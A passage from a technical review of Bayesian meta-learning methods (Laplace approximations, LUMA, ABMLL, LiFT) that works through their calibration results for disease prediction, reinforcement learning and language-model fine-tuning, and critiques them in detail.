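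These tests can show whether the total uncertainty about a label is right, including the part that comes from unknown parameters, but not whether the transformer has a correct posterior over the parameters, because it does not output one and many posteriors can give the same prediction for a single label. Wakayama and Suzuki cite a 2025 study by Arik Reuter and colleagues in which transformers carried out full posterior inference, and that output can be compared with a reference posterior.

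A user can still separate the two sources of uncertainty by adding an imagined label to the support set and checking how much the predicted variance falls. In the two-weight problem, the label at (1, −1) has a variance of 2.25, of which 0.25 is noise. After one label at that input, the exact variance for a repeat measurement drops to 0.47. A transformer that treated all the uncertainty as noise would still predict a variance of 2.25. The method requires predictions that are consistent whatever the order of the examples. Zhu and colleagues' architecture does not enforce this, but they found that changing the order had little effect.

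A reference also requires a known prior and likelihood, so a match on simulated tasks does not guarantee one on real data. Zhu and colleagues tried the same approach on air temperatures from ERA5. When training and test examples came from random samples of 2019, adding two related data sets improved the test NLL from −2.02 to −2.33. When they trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second, adding them worsened the NLL from −0.39 to 7.13 and raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. If the model had predicted the same variance for every point, the two worse figures would imply a predicted standard deviation of about 0.29 and a typical error of 1.12. Adding the related data sets had improved the model's scores on the validation data, which came from the last two weeks of the first half-year.

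## Laplace approximations added after training: disease prediction and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues' transformer was confidently wrong when predicting temperatures for a part of the year that its training data did not cover. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, face the same problem over a longer gap. They train on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 and predict how severe a patient's dementia is in scans from 2016 to 2025. To limit overconfidence, they add a Laplace approximation after training, whereas Grant and colleagues used one during meta-training.

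### A network that outputs each patient's last layer

Each patient is a task. The support set contains the patient's past scans with their dates and severity labels (normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease), and the query is a new scan with its date. The training set has 942 observations from 242 people, or about four per person. A prediction takes four steps:

1. A pretrained image model and a small convolutional network reduce each scan to 64 numbers.
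2. A second network reads one past scan with its date and label, and outputs a full weight matrix for the last layer of a classifier.
3. The average of these matrices over the patient's past scans gives the patient's matrix Ŵ.
4. A third network turns the new scan and its date into a feature vector h(x), and the class probabilities are the softmax of Ŵh(x).

The network trains by predicting all of a patient's labels from a random subset of them. This rewards copying, because some of the labels it has to predict are already in its input.

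VERSA outputs a Gaussian over the last-layer weights, whereas this network outputs a single matrix, Ŵ. Hoffmann and Klein get a distribution by treating Ŵ as the peak of a posterior. They put a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ<sub>w</sub>² on every last-layer weight, compute the curvature at Ŵ from the patient's own past scans with Kronecker factors, and invert it. They then sample scores for the new scan and average the resulting probabilities. This last-layer Laplace approximation takes one or two seconds per patient on a laptop processor and leaves the other layers as point estimates.

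### Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its data

Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, plus a constant, within each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the class scores are

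$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a,$$

with a fixed matrix V and vector a. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for almost every x, provided that no region's V has two identical rows. The growth has nothing to do with evidence.

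For example, a classifier might learn from three years of scans that the score for Alzheimer's disease rises by 0.4 a year relative to the other two classes. The shift is only 1.2 over those three years, but if it continues for 17 years it reaches 6.8, and the classifier gives a patient who started with equal scores a 99.8% probability of Alzheimer's. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers this to 94%, but the probability still approaches one as time goes on.

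Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to the case where only the date grows and the scan stays fixed. Their proof treats the scan's contribution to the first layer as a constant. The condition on V must then hold for the column that multiplies time, but their statement of the theorem does not require this. A network whose output did not depend on the date could satisfy the original condition, yet its confidence would never change as the date grows. A trained network is unlikely to be completely independent of the date, so the conclusion probably holds in practice. It also holds for the meta-learner, because a patient's history changes V and a but leaves the scores linear in time.

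### What a Gaussian on the last layer changes

For a classifier with two classes, let the last-layer weights have mean m and covariance Σ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation to the averaged prediction, with g the logistic function:

$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx g\!\left(\frac{m^\top h(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,h(x)^\top\Sigma\,h(x)}}\right).$$

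Far from the data, the numerator grows in proportion to the length of h(x), and so does the square root. Their ratio therefore levels off, and the confidence stays below

$$g\!\left(\frac{\|m\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. A Gaussian on the last layer alone is enough for this bound. The result does not require the Gaussian to be close to the posterior, and Kristiadi and colleagues say so.

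For the classifier with one positive example at x = 1 and a prior variance of 100, the point estimate gives a positive label a probability of 1 at a very large x, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.75. The exact probability is 0.95, because 5% of the posterior lies below zero. The Laplace approximation corrects the point estimate's overconfidence but is itself underconfident, so low confidence far from the data does not prove that the approximate posterior is accurate.

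The bound also depends heavily on the prior variance. In a Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance lowers confidence everywhere, and a variance near zero recovers the point estimate. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that tuning the variance on ordinary validation data is inadequate because those points lie near the training data. They chose the value that gave accurate predictions on validation images and high entropy on images of random noise.

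Their theorem covers only two classes, and they write that extending it is not straightforward. They tested more classes in experiments with noise images scaled up 2,000 times. On these images, last-layer Laplace reduced the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, last-layer Laplace left the average confidence at 99.9%, while a Laplace approximation over all layers reduced it to 55.6%. Hoffmann and Klein's abstract describes their model as guaranteed to be less overconfident in the long term, but the theorem does not cover their model, because they have three classes of patient and ten classes in their simulation.

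Even with two classes, confidence far from the training data need not fall to 50%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute this to the output variance growing only with the square of the distance from the data. They use a Gaussian process to add infinitely many ReLU features, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the prediction becomes maximally uncertain far from the data.

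### Simulated patients

Hoffmann and Klein first tested the method on a simulated disease with ten severity levels. Severity depends on time and brain lesion size through a function drawn from a Gaussian process. The models were trained on data from April 2019 to June 2020, received 10 to 20 past observations per patient, and made predictions for 1,000 patients inside and outside that period. The results are averages over ten training runs.

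Both versions were right 78% of the time inside the window and about 14% of the time outside it. Outside the window, the Laplace approximation reduced the ECE from 0.64 to 0.39 and the Brier score from 1.44 to 1.15. These reductions are large compared with the variation between runs.

The corrected predictions are still poor. If the classifier is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.39 at 14% accuracy means its average confidence is about 53%, down from 78%. A uniform guess over ten classes would have a Brier score of 0.90, which is better than the score of either version. Because the process that generated the data is known, a long sampling run could have provided nearly exact predictions for reference, but the comparison includes only the two learned models.

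### Real patients

The patient data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study, and the training scans are from its first phase. Hoffmann and Klein compared a classifier that uses only the current scan and date with the meta-learner, which also uses the patient's history from the first phase. They tested each model with and without the Laplace approximation.

| Model | ECE, 2006–2008 | ECE, 2016–2022 | ECE, 2023–2025 | NLL, 2016–2022 | NLL, 2023–2025 |
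|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Scan only, Laplace | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Scan and history | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Scan and history, Laplace | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from the history. In 2016–2022, it reduces the ECE by 0.30 without any Bayesian step, and the Laplace approximation reduces it by another 0.04. Near the training period, Laplace does not help the meta-learner.

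For 2023–2025, the drop in ECE from 0.28 to 0.18 may be due to chance, because the test set has only 11 observations, one per person, and the ECE uses 15 bins. A different label for one person could change the ECE by up to 0.09. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 64% confidence in all 11 predictions would have an expected ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone. If its confidences were scattered around 64% so that each prediction had its own bin, the expected ECE would be about 0.46. Both measured values lie between these two figures.

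The 2016–2022 set is larger, with 92 observations from 42 people, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences would have an ECE of about 0.11 on it. Repeated scans of the same person also make the effective sample smaller. The tables of patient results have no error bars.

Laplace does not improve the meta-learner on proper scoring rules. The NLL is the same with and without it in both later periods, while the Brier score stays at 0.44 in the first and rises from 0.46 to 0.47 in the second. In the simulation, where Laplace removed real overconfidence, the Brier score fell along with the ECE. In the patient data, the change in ECE more likely came from slightly lower confidences moving a few predictions into other bins.

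The meta-learner almost certainly gave every later scan the same label, presumably "normal", the majority class in the training period. Hoffmann and Klein measure classification by macro-F1, the average over the three classes of the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. A classifier that always predicts one class has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for that class, where p is the class's share of the data, and zero for the other two. Its macro-F1 is 27.10% if 63 of the 92 observations belong to that class, and 25.93% if 7 of the 11 do. The meta-learner's two scores match these to the last digit. Hoffmann and Klein included an always-normal classifier in the comparison for 2006–2008 but left it out for the later periods, calling it uninformative there.

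History did prevent a collapse into wrong labels in the later periods, where the scan-only classifier has a macro-F1 of about 6%. But the meta-learner's NLL of 0.74 is no clear improvement on a forecaster that gives everyone the same three probabilities, equal to the class frequencies in 2016–2022. That forecaster would have an NLL between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on how the other 29 observations split. The later results therefore do not show that the meta-learner can tell patients apart after eight years or more, and they suggest that it had little overconfidence left for a Laplace approximation to remove.

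### The centre and width of a patient's Gaussian

A Laplace approximation should be centred on a peak of the posterior, but Ŵ may not be a peak of a particular patient's posterior, because the network that outputs it learned to do well on average over patients. Hoffmann and Klein trained without a penalty on the weights, which they describe as using a prior of infinite variance, and then chose a finite σ<sub>w</sub>² for the curvature. The centre and width of the approximation are therefore based on different priors, as in LLAMA.

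The one-weight classifier shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the patient has one positive example at x = 1, and the network outputs a weight of 3 because that worked for other patients. The exact posterior has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.91, and it gives a second positive a probability of 0.59. The Gaussian centered on the network's output has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.98, and it gives a probability of 0.93. If the 3 is justified as knowledge from other patients, the prior that determines the width must include that knowledge too.

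The patient's history has little influence on the width. Four past scans can constrain the last-layer weights along at most four directions of the feature space. In all other directions only the prior contributes to the Hessian, so the variance there is σ<sub>w</sub>² before the Kronecker approximation. The uncertainty about a scan many years later therefore probably depends more on σ<sub>w</sub>² than on the patient's history.

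Hoffmann and Klein set σ<sub>w</sub>² using a small fraction of both in-sample and out-of-sample data. In their paper, "out-of-sample" refers to the later study phases, so the method may have used data from the periods it was tested on, while the deterministic meta-learner was not adjusted at all. A single temperature fitted to the same data would have been a useful control. Temperature scaling cannot prevent overconfidence in the limit, but it might do as well as Laplace over a gap of 8 to 17 years.

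### A recurrent network with a Laplace approximation

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains in many environments and must work out from its actions and rewards which kind it is in now. A common design is a recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers, the hidden state z<sub>t</sub>, after each observation. This state acts as a point estimate of the task. De Vries and colleagues turn this estimate into a Gaussian without retraining the network, and call the result a Laplace variational recurrent network.

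They assume that each past observation x<sub>i</sub> defines a Gaussian with variance 1 whose mean is f(x<sub>i</sub>; z), the state that the network would reach from z after seeing x<sub>i</sub>. With a flat prior, the precision matrix at the current state is

$$\Lambda_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}J_iJ_i^\top,\qquad J_i=\nabla_z f(x_i;z)\big|_{z=z_t}.$$

The calculation needs only derivatives of the trained network. Since z has 32 or 64 entries, the matrix is small enough to keep in full. De Vries and colleagues tried two main versions, one that recomputes the sum over the history at each new state and one that adds the latest term to a running total.

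The method requires z<sub>t</sub> to be a peak of the posterior, an assumption the paper calls "quite strict". As with Ŵ, training the network well on average does not guarantee that this holds.

Their comparison is with an ordinary variational recurrent network, in which an extra output layer predicts the mean and covariance of the Gaussian and trains on an ELBO with a down-weighted KL term. They used three kinds of task:

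- regression on noiseless curves made of a few sine waves
- a bandit with five arms whose reward probabilities change from task to task
- a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal

Every experiment had 30 training runs.

In regression, the running-total version predicted at least as well as the baselines, whether it was present from the start or added after training. The version that recomputes the sum made predictions much worse when added to a trained network. De Vries and colleagues suggest that its Gaussian was too wide, so samples fell outside the range of hidden states the rest of the network had learned to handle.

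In the bandit and grid tasks, the Laplace network usually earned about as much reward as the variational one, with fewer parameters to train. But the plain recurrent network performed best, varied least and trained fastest, so better knowledge of the agent's uncertainty did not lead to better decisions in these tests. On the bandit, all the Bayesian methods were unstable, and only about half of the runs learned to explore well.

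The method is therefore mainly useful for diagnosing trained networks. De Vries and colleagues expect a sound posterior to narrow and settle as observations arrive, with the KL divergence between successive posteriors going to zero. When they added the running-total version to a trained recurrent network, the posterior kept narrowing but the KL divergence grew. They conclude that networks trained with point estimates are overconfident and never settle.

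The formula itself produces part of this result. The matrix J<sub>i</sub>J<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup> has no negative eigenvalues, so the posterior can never widen as these terms accumulate. As it narrows, the KL divergence grows even if the hidden state keeps moving by the same amount. A shift of 0.1 in one direction adds 0.05 nats when the precision is 10 and 0.25 nats when it is 50. The experiment shows that the hidden state keeps moving, but the claim of overconfidence depends on the precision being right.

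This is doubtful, because the precision measures how well the network remembers its state, which is not the same as how much it has learned about the task. An observation that carries no information about the task should leave the state unchanged, so f(x<sub>i</sub>; z) = z and J<sub>i</sub> is the identity matrix. The formula still adds a full unit of precision in every direction. An observation that makes the network discard its old state entirely has J<sub>i</sub> = 0 and adds no precision.

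The grid would have allowed a direct check of the Gaussian because the correct probabilities are known. The goal is equally likely to be on any unvisited tile until the agent finds it, and then its location is certain. A small network trained to locate the goal from samples of the hidden state could have shown whether the Gaussian represents these probabilities, but De Vries and colleagues compare only trends in entropy and KL divergence. They also state that their method reveals overconfidence but does not correct it.

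### Exact inference on a linearised network

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, avoid the search for a peak by changing the model. Their method, LUMA, replaces the network with its linear approximation around shared weights θ<sub>0</sub>. The prediction is then J(x)w plus noise, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight and w is the task's correction to the weights. With a Gaussian prior N(μ, Σ) on w, this is Bayesian linear regression, like the two-weight problem but with more features. It is also a Gaussian process with kernel

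$$k(x,x')=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x')^\top,$$

so the posterior has a closed form. Training maximises the exact marginal likelihood of the support sets over θ<sub>0</sub>, μ and Σ, so the biases that a loose ELBO causes in a learned prior do not arise.

The inference is exact for the linear model, but that model can differ from the network. For example, the network y = φ<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>x has the linear approximation (φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − 1)x around (1, 1). If the weights are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the output at x = 1 has a variance of 3 in the network and 2 in the linear model. Around (0, 0), both derivatives are zero, so the linear model cannot learn. LUMA learns θ<sub>0</sub> and the prior together, which lets it choose a useful point for the approximation. If only the last layer is uncertain, the linear form is exact, and LUMA becomes nearly identical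 to ALPaCA, a 2018 last-layer method by James Harrison and colleagues.

A full prior covariance matrix over all the weights is too large for most networks, so the prior needs a further restriction. Park and colleagues let the weights vary only along the ten directions that affect the predictions most, and learn one prior variance for each. The prior variance is zero in every other direction, so once a support set has determined the weights' positions along these ten, the predicted uncertainty shrinks to the noise level everywhere, even for a task that the ten directions cannot describe.

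On sine waves with five support points, LUMA's mean squared error was 0.0026, against 0.049 for a conditional neural process and 0.22 for MAML. On a harder problem, estimating the orientation of an object from images, LUMA's average error was 18.9° with five examples, against 21.3° for deep kernel transfer, and 7.7° with ten examples, against 3.9°.

LUMA can also flag a support set that does not resemble the training tasks. For K support labels y with prior mean μ<sub>S</sub> and covariance C, which includes the noise, the score is the NLL under the learned prior:

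$$\tfrac12\Big[(y-\mu_S)^\top C^{-1}(y-\mu_S)+\log\det C+K\log 2\pi\Big].$$

A high score means the labels were unlikely under the prior. Park and colleagues measure detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar task gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the first test, sine waves were familiar, and straight lines and parabolas were not. In the second, sine waves and lines were familiar, and LUMA used a mixture of two Gaussian processes. Each cell below gives the AUC with 5 and with 10 support points.

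| Method | Sines familiar | Sines and lines familiar |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Conditional neural process | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.84 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.42 |

Deep kernel transfer also has exact inference for regression, yet it gives unfamiliar tasks higher familiarity scores than the real tasks, so the difference must come from the learned prior. A general smooth kernel probably assigns higher likelihood to lines and shallow parabolas than to sine waves with large amplitudes.

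The test is easy for a method with a good prior. The best-fitting sine wave from the training family has a typical error of 1.7 on the line y = 0.5x at the inputs −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, more than 30 times the standard deviation of the noise in the support labels (0.05). A sine wave with a slightly different frequency would be a more informative test. The AUC also depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it could stay near 1 even if the predicted variances were far from correct. The other results are prediction errors, which do not measure how often the true curve falls inside LUMA's intervals.

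With the mixture, the predictions are no longer exact even for the linear model, because LUMA uses only whichever of the two Gaussian processes makes the support labels more probable. If a few points from a short range of x have a 55% probability of coming from a line and a 45% probability of coming from a sine wave, LUMA predicts as if they certainly came from a line. The closed form also requires Gaussian noise, so the method covers only regression. Predicting a diagnosis from a patient's scans is classification, so it would still require an approximation such as Laplace's.

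## Amortised variational inference for language models

LUMA's closed form covers only regression, but a language model that answers multiple-choice questions is a classifier with billions of weights. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, extend Ravi and Beatson's ABML to models of this size and call the result ABMLL. In the first version, presented at a workshop in November 2025, they tested Meta's Llama3-8B on one unseen data set. In a 2026 revision, they added Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and many more test tasks.

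### Four pairs of small matrices

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model without changing its pretrained weights. For a weight matrix W<sub>0</sub>, it learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million entries in the full matrix.

ABMLL trains four such pairs where ordinary LoRA trains one:

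$$\mu_\theta=B_1A_1,\quad \sigma_\theta=B_2A_2+c,\quad \mu_\phi=B_3A_3,\quad \sigma_\phi=B_4A_4+c.$$

The first two pairs define the prior that all tasks share, and the last two define the approximate posterior for one task:

$$p(\phi\mid\theta)=\mathcal N(W_0+\mu_\theta,\,\sigma_\theta^2),\qquad q(\phi\mid S)=\mathcal N(W_0+\mu_\phi,\,\sigma_\phi^2).$$

The constant c is e<sup>−20</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>), so the learned products determine nearly all of the width. Zhang and colleagues adapt the query, value and output matrices of the attention layers, which contain 1.2 billion weights in Llama3-8B. Storing a separate mean and variance for every weight in both Gaussians would take 4.8 billion numbers, whereas the four pairs contain only 22 million.

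Both Gaussians are still mean-field, and the low rank adds another restriction. Even if a task determines one weight precisely, that weight's distribution can hardly narrow without changing the widths of the distributions for other weights in the same row and column.

A separate prior on the shared parameters pulls μ<sub>θ</sub> towards zero, and so towards the pretrained model, and puts a Gamma(1, 0.01) distribution on the precision 1/σ<sub>θ</sub>². The Gamma density is highest at zero precision, so this term always favours a wider Gaussian.

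Training visits one task at a time:

1. Take five gradient steps on the task's two pairs, each on a new batch of two questions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood under sampled weights plus β times the KL divergence from q to the prior.
2. Take one step on the shared pairs, using the same loss plus β times the penalty from the prior on θ.
3. Reset the task's pairs to the values of the shared ones and move on to the next task.

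As in ABML, memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

### The weight on the KL terms

The KL divergence sums over 1.2 billion weights, while the log-likelihood of one multiple-choice answer is usually a few nats at most. If every weight's posterior were 0.001 nats from its prior, the total would be 1.2 million nats, and the data would have almost no influence. Zhang and colleagues therefore set β, the weight on the KL term, to 10<sup>−8</sup>, which reduces that total to 0.012 nats.

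They chose β from eight values between 1 and 10<sup>−10</sup>, with one random seed, in their main test setting. They report results for three of these values and for a much smaller one:

| β | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true ELBO) | 64.5% | 0.395 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 70.4% | 0.289 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 75.2% | 0.262 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 60.6% | 0.395 |

In the two-weight regression problem, a β of 0.15 already made every mean-field prediction overconfident. A β of 10<sup>−8</sup> is like counting each support example 100 million times, and the best posterior under that objective is almost a point. ABMLL doesn't reach this optimum because it stops after a few small steps. For a new task it also drops the KL term, so no term in the objective favours a wide posterior. The remaining width comes mostly from meta-training, and it probably differs little between a clear task and an ambiguous one.

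The poor result at 10<sup>−16</sup> may reflect how the shared parameters are trained. In the printed algorithm, they appear explicitly only in the KL terms, so with almost no weight on those terms they learn little from the training tasks. Accuracy would then drop whether or not the Gaussians represent uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the Bayesian terms are needed for good uncertainty estimates.

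### Accuracy on new tasks

The main setting, cls-45, has 34 training tasks and 15 test tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or checking a factual claim. All use multiple-choice questions with at most four options. For each test task, the model takes five gradient steps on five batches of two questions, so it learns from ten labelled examples. Six of the test tasks come from two collections of tweets and online comments that also supply training tasks.

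The other four settings are cls-23, natural language inference (NLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another), paraphrase detection, and multiple-choice question answering (MCQA). Cls-23 has the same test tasks but different training tasks. One data set, SICK, appears in both the training and test lists for NLI.

The main baseline is Reptile, a meta-learner without a posterior. It trains on one task for a few steps and then moves the shared weights halfway towards the result. The accuracies below are averages over three random seeds.

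| Model and method | cls-45 | cls-23 | NLI | Paraphrase | MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Reptile | 73.0% | 72.7% | 83.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama3, ABMLL | 75.2% | 73.3% | 82.2% | 61.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2, Reptile | 72.9% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2, ABMLL | 74.1% | 72.4% | 83.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

ABMLL wins six of the ten comparisons. It loses to Reptile on NLI with Llama3 and on MCQA with Qwen2, where it is no better than the pretrained model (77.5%). On MCQA with Llama3, it trails by 0.3 points, slightly more than the standard errors. The gap on paraphrases with Llama3 is within the standard errors.

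On cls-45, Llama3 with ordinary LoRA, trained on all tasks shuffled together, reached 71.6%. Structured LoRA, a more demanding control, trains for five steps on one task at a time, as ABMLL does, but without the Gaussians. It reached 74.5%, compared with 75.2% for ABMLL. Zhang and colleagues give the standard error of the ABMLL result as 0.0 in one table and 1.9 in another. If 1.9 is right, ABMLL's 0.7-point lead is less than half the standard error.

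### Calibration on new tasks

These are the ECE values for Llama3 in the same five settings:

| Method | cls-45 | cls-23 | NLI | Paraphrase | MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.419 | 0.430 | 0.276 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.433 | 0.286 |
| Structured LoRA | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.477 | 0.290 |
| Reptile | 0.278 | 0.284 | 0.242 | 0.404 | 0.277 |
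| ABMLL | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.237 | 0.413 | 0.275 |

ABMLL has the lowest ECE in four columns, but it beats Reptile by more than 0.005 only on cls-45 (0.016) and cls-23 (0.011). Those two settings share their 15 test tasks, and Zhang and colleagues list the same tasks for validation and testing, so they tuned β on the tasks where ABMLL leads by the most. On MCQA, ABMLL's ECE is practically the same as the pretrained model's.

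The revision also combines the methods with MetaICL, which trains a model on prompts that contain solved examples. This version adds two harder collections, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and ChemBench (chemistry). The ECE values were:

| Model and method | cls-45 | cls-23 | NLI | Paraphrase | MCQA | LegalBench | ChemBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, MetaICL | 0.301 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.411 | 0.251 | 0.265 | 0.403 |
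| Llama3, with Reptile | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.392 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.393 |
| Llama3, with ABMLL | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.207 | 0.402 | 0.244 | 0.285 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2, MetaICL | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.213 | 0.291 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2, with Reptile | 0.278 | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.314 | 0.212 | 0.252 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2, with ABMLL | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.227 | 0.288 | 0.217 | 0.246 | 0.397 |

ABMLL has the lowest ECE on cls-45 and NLI for both models, and on paraphrases for Qwen2. The methods are close in most of the other columns. On LegalBench, whose tasks differ most from the training tasks, ABMLL with Llama3 is the most accurate of the three methods (79.5%) but has the highest ECE, above that of plain MetaICL.

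### Errors that are too large for overconfidence

The ECE values are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Overconfidence alone cannot raise the ECE above the share of wrong answers, yet for Llama3 on cls-45, ABMLL gets 24.8% wrong and has an ECE of 0.262. The ECE also exceeds the share of wrong answers in all ten results for ABMLL and Reptile in the first Llama3 table.

Underconfidence cannot explain the paraphrase result either. These questions have two options, so if their probabilities sum to one, a model's confidence in its preferred answer is at least 50%. With an accuracy of 61.6%, underconfidence could contribute at most 0.116, well below the reported 0.413.

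Perhaps the confidences do not sum to one over the options, or the calculation averages the ECE over small groups of questions. The second possibility would be serious because a lower ECE could then mean more overconfidence. In the extreme case of one question per group, a classifier that is right 75% of the time gets an ECE of 0.375 if it always reports 75% confidence, but only 0.25 if it always reports 100%. NLL or the Brier score would avoid this problem.

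One example in the first version does show ABMLL being more cautious than the pretrained model. The question asks who "was being sued" after Jason approached Steven to deliver a subpoena, which is ambiguous because "approached" could mean that Jason asked Steven to deliver it. The pretrained model gave the wrong answer a probability of 90.5% and ABMLL gave it 79.8%, which lowers the NLL from 2.35 to 1.60. However, a single question cannot show how the model behaves on average.

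### A posterior or a regulariser

At inference, ABMLL predicts with one sample of the weights instead of averaging over its approximate posterior. When plausible weights give conflicting answers, a single sample produces a confident prediction where the average would be uncertain.

Predicting from one sample can be worse than using a point estimate. In the two-weight problem, the point estimate's nominal 95% intervals contain the label at (1, −1) 49% of the time. Replacing the point estimate with one draw from the exact posterior lowers this coverage to 37%, because the draw adds error without widening the interval. Any benefit from ABMLL's Gaussians must therefore come from their effect on training.

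Structured LoRA's ECE is higher than ABMLL's in all five Llama3 settings, by 0.015 to 0.065, so something in ABMLL's training lowers the reported error. But Reptile, which has no distribution over the weights, achieves nearly all of this reduction on NLI and MCQA and a larger reduction on paraphrases. ABMLL and Reptile both learn shared weights from which a few steps solve a task, and this probably accounts for most of the improvement outside cls-45 and cls-23.

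The pruning results fit the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues set the 30% of neurons with the smallest magnitudes in each layer embedding to zero. On NLI, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.0% for ABMLL and from 83.3% to 74.3% for Reptile. A network trained with noisy weights should tolerate small changes to them, whether or not the noise has the width of a posterior. Weight decay, a simpler regulariser, helped less under pruning and lowered accuracy when nothing was pruned. LoRA trained with random noise of a fixed size would be a closer control.

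One could test this directly, without new training, by comparing the NLL of a trained ABMLL model's predictions from its mean weights, from one sample, and from an average over many samples. If the mean weights did as well as the average, the better calibration would come from regularised training rather than from averaging over weights. The published comparisons change the training method each time, so they cannot separate these explanations.

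### Sampling LoRA weights with a hierarchical model

Kim and Hospedales (2025), in *LiFT*, put the distribution on the LoRA matrices themselves, which have far fewer entries than the full weight matrices. They treat the shared LoRA values θ as random, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which corresponds to the pretrained model. Each task's values φ<sub>j</sub> follow a Gaussian centred on θ. This is the hierarchical model in its plain form, and the method draws samples from its posterior by visiting the training tasks in turn:

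1. Move θ along the gradient of its log posterior and add random noise. A running total stores the pull from every task, so this step does not have to revisit them all.
2. Do the same for φ<sub>j</sub>, using the task's data and the current θ.
3. Replace task j's old contribution to the running total with the new one.

After an initial period, the method summarises the samples of θ as a mixture of K Gaussians, updating the mixture with each new sample. For a new task, the mixture serves as the prior, and further noisy gradient steps sample the task's LoRA values. The mixture can represent several kinds of task, whereas ABMLL uses a single Gaussian. However, the method must store a set of LoRA matrices for every training task, on disk if necessary.

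Kim and Hospedales tested their sampler on regression tasks with two weights and 20 examples each, where the posterior over θ can be calculated exactly. The KL divergence between the sampled estimate and the exact posterior converged towards zero with 10 to 1,000 tasks. This supports the sampler, though LoRA weights in a neural network have many thousands of dimensions and a posterior that is far from Gaussian.

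Their main experiments use BART-base, a small language model from 2019, and the CrossFit collection, with 32 training examples per task. Averaged over seven splits, their method scored 51.9, Bayesian MAML 47.9 and ABML 47.3. Fine-tuning without any meta-training scored 46.7, so ABML, the algorithm behind ABMLL, improved on it by only 0.6 points.

They measured calibration on two of the test tasks, detecting racial hate speech (ethos-race) and judging whether a text commits its author to a claim (superglue-cb):

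| Method | ECE, ethos-race | NLL, ethos-race | ECE, superglue-cb | NLL, superglue-cb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.180 | 0.708 | 0.168 | 0.749 |
| Bayesian MAML, 5 particles | 0.115 | 0.642 | 0.144 | 0.783 |
| ABML | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.157 | 0.997 |
| LiFT, K = 1 | 0.090 | 0.333 | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| LiFT, K = 3 | 0.070 | 0.302 | 0.137 | 0.772 |
| LiFT, K = 5 | 0.094 | 0.399 | 0.119 | 0.668 |

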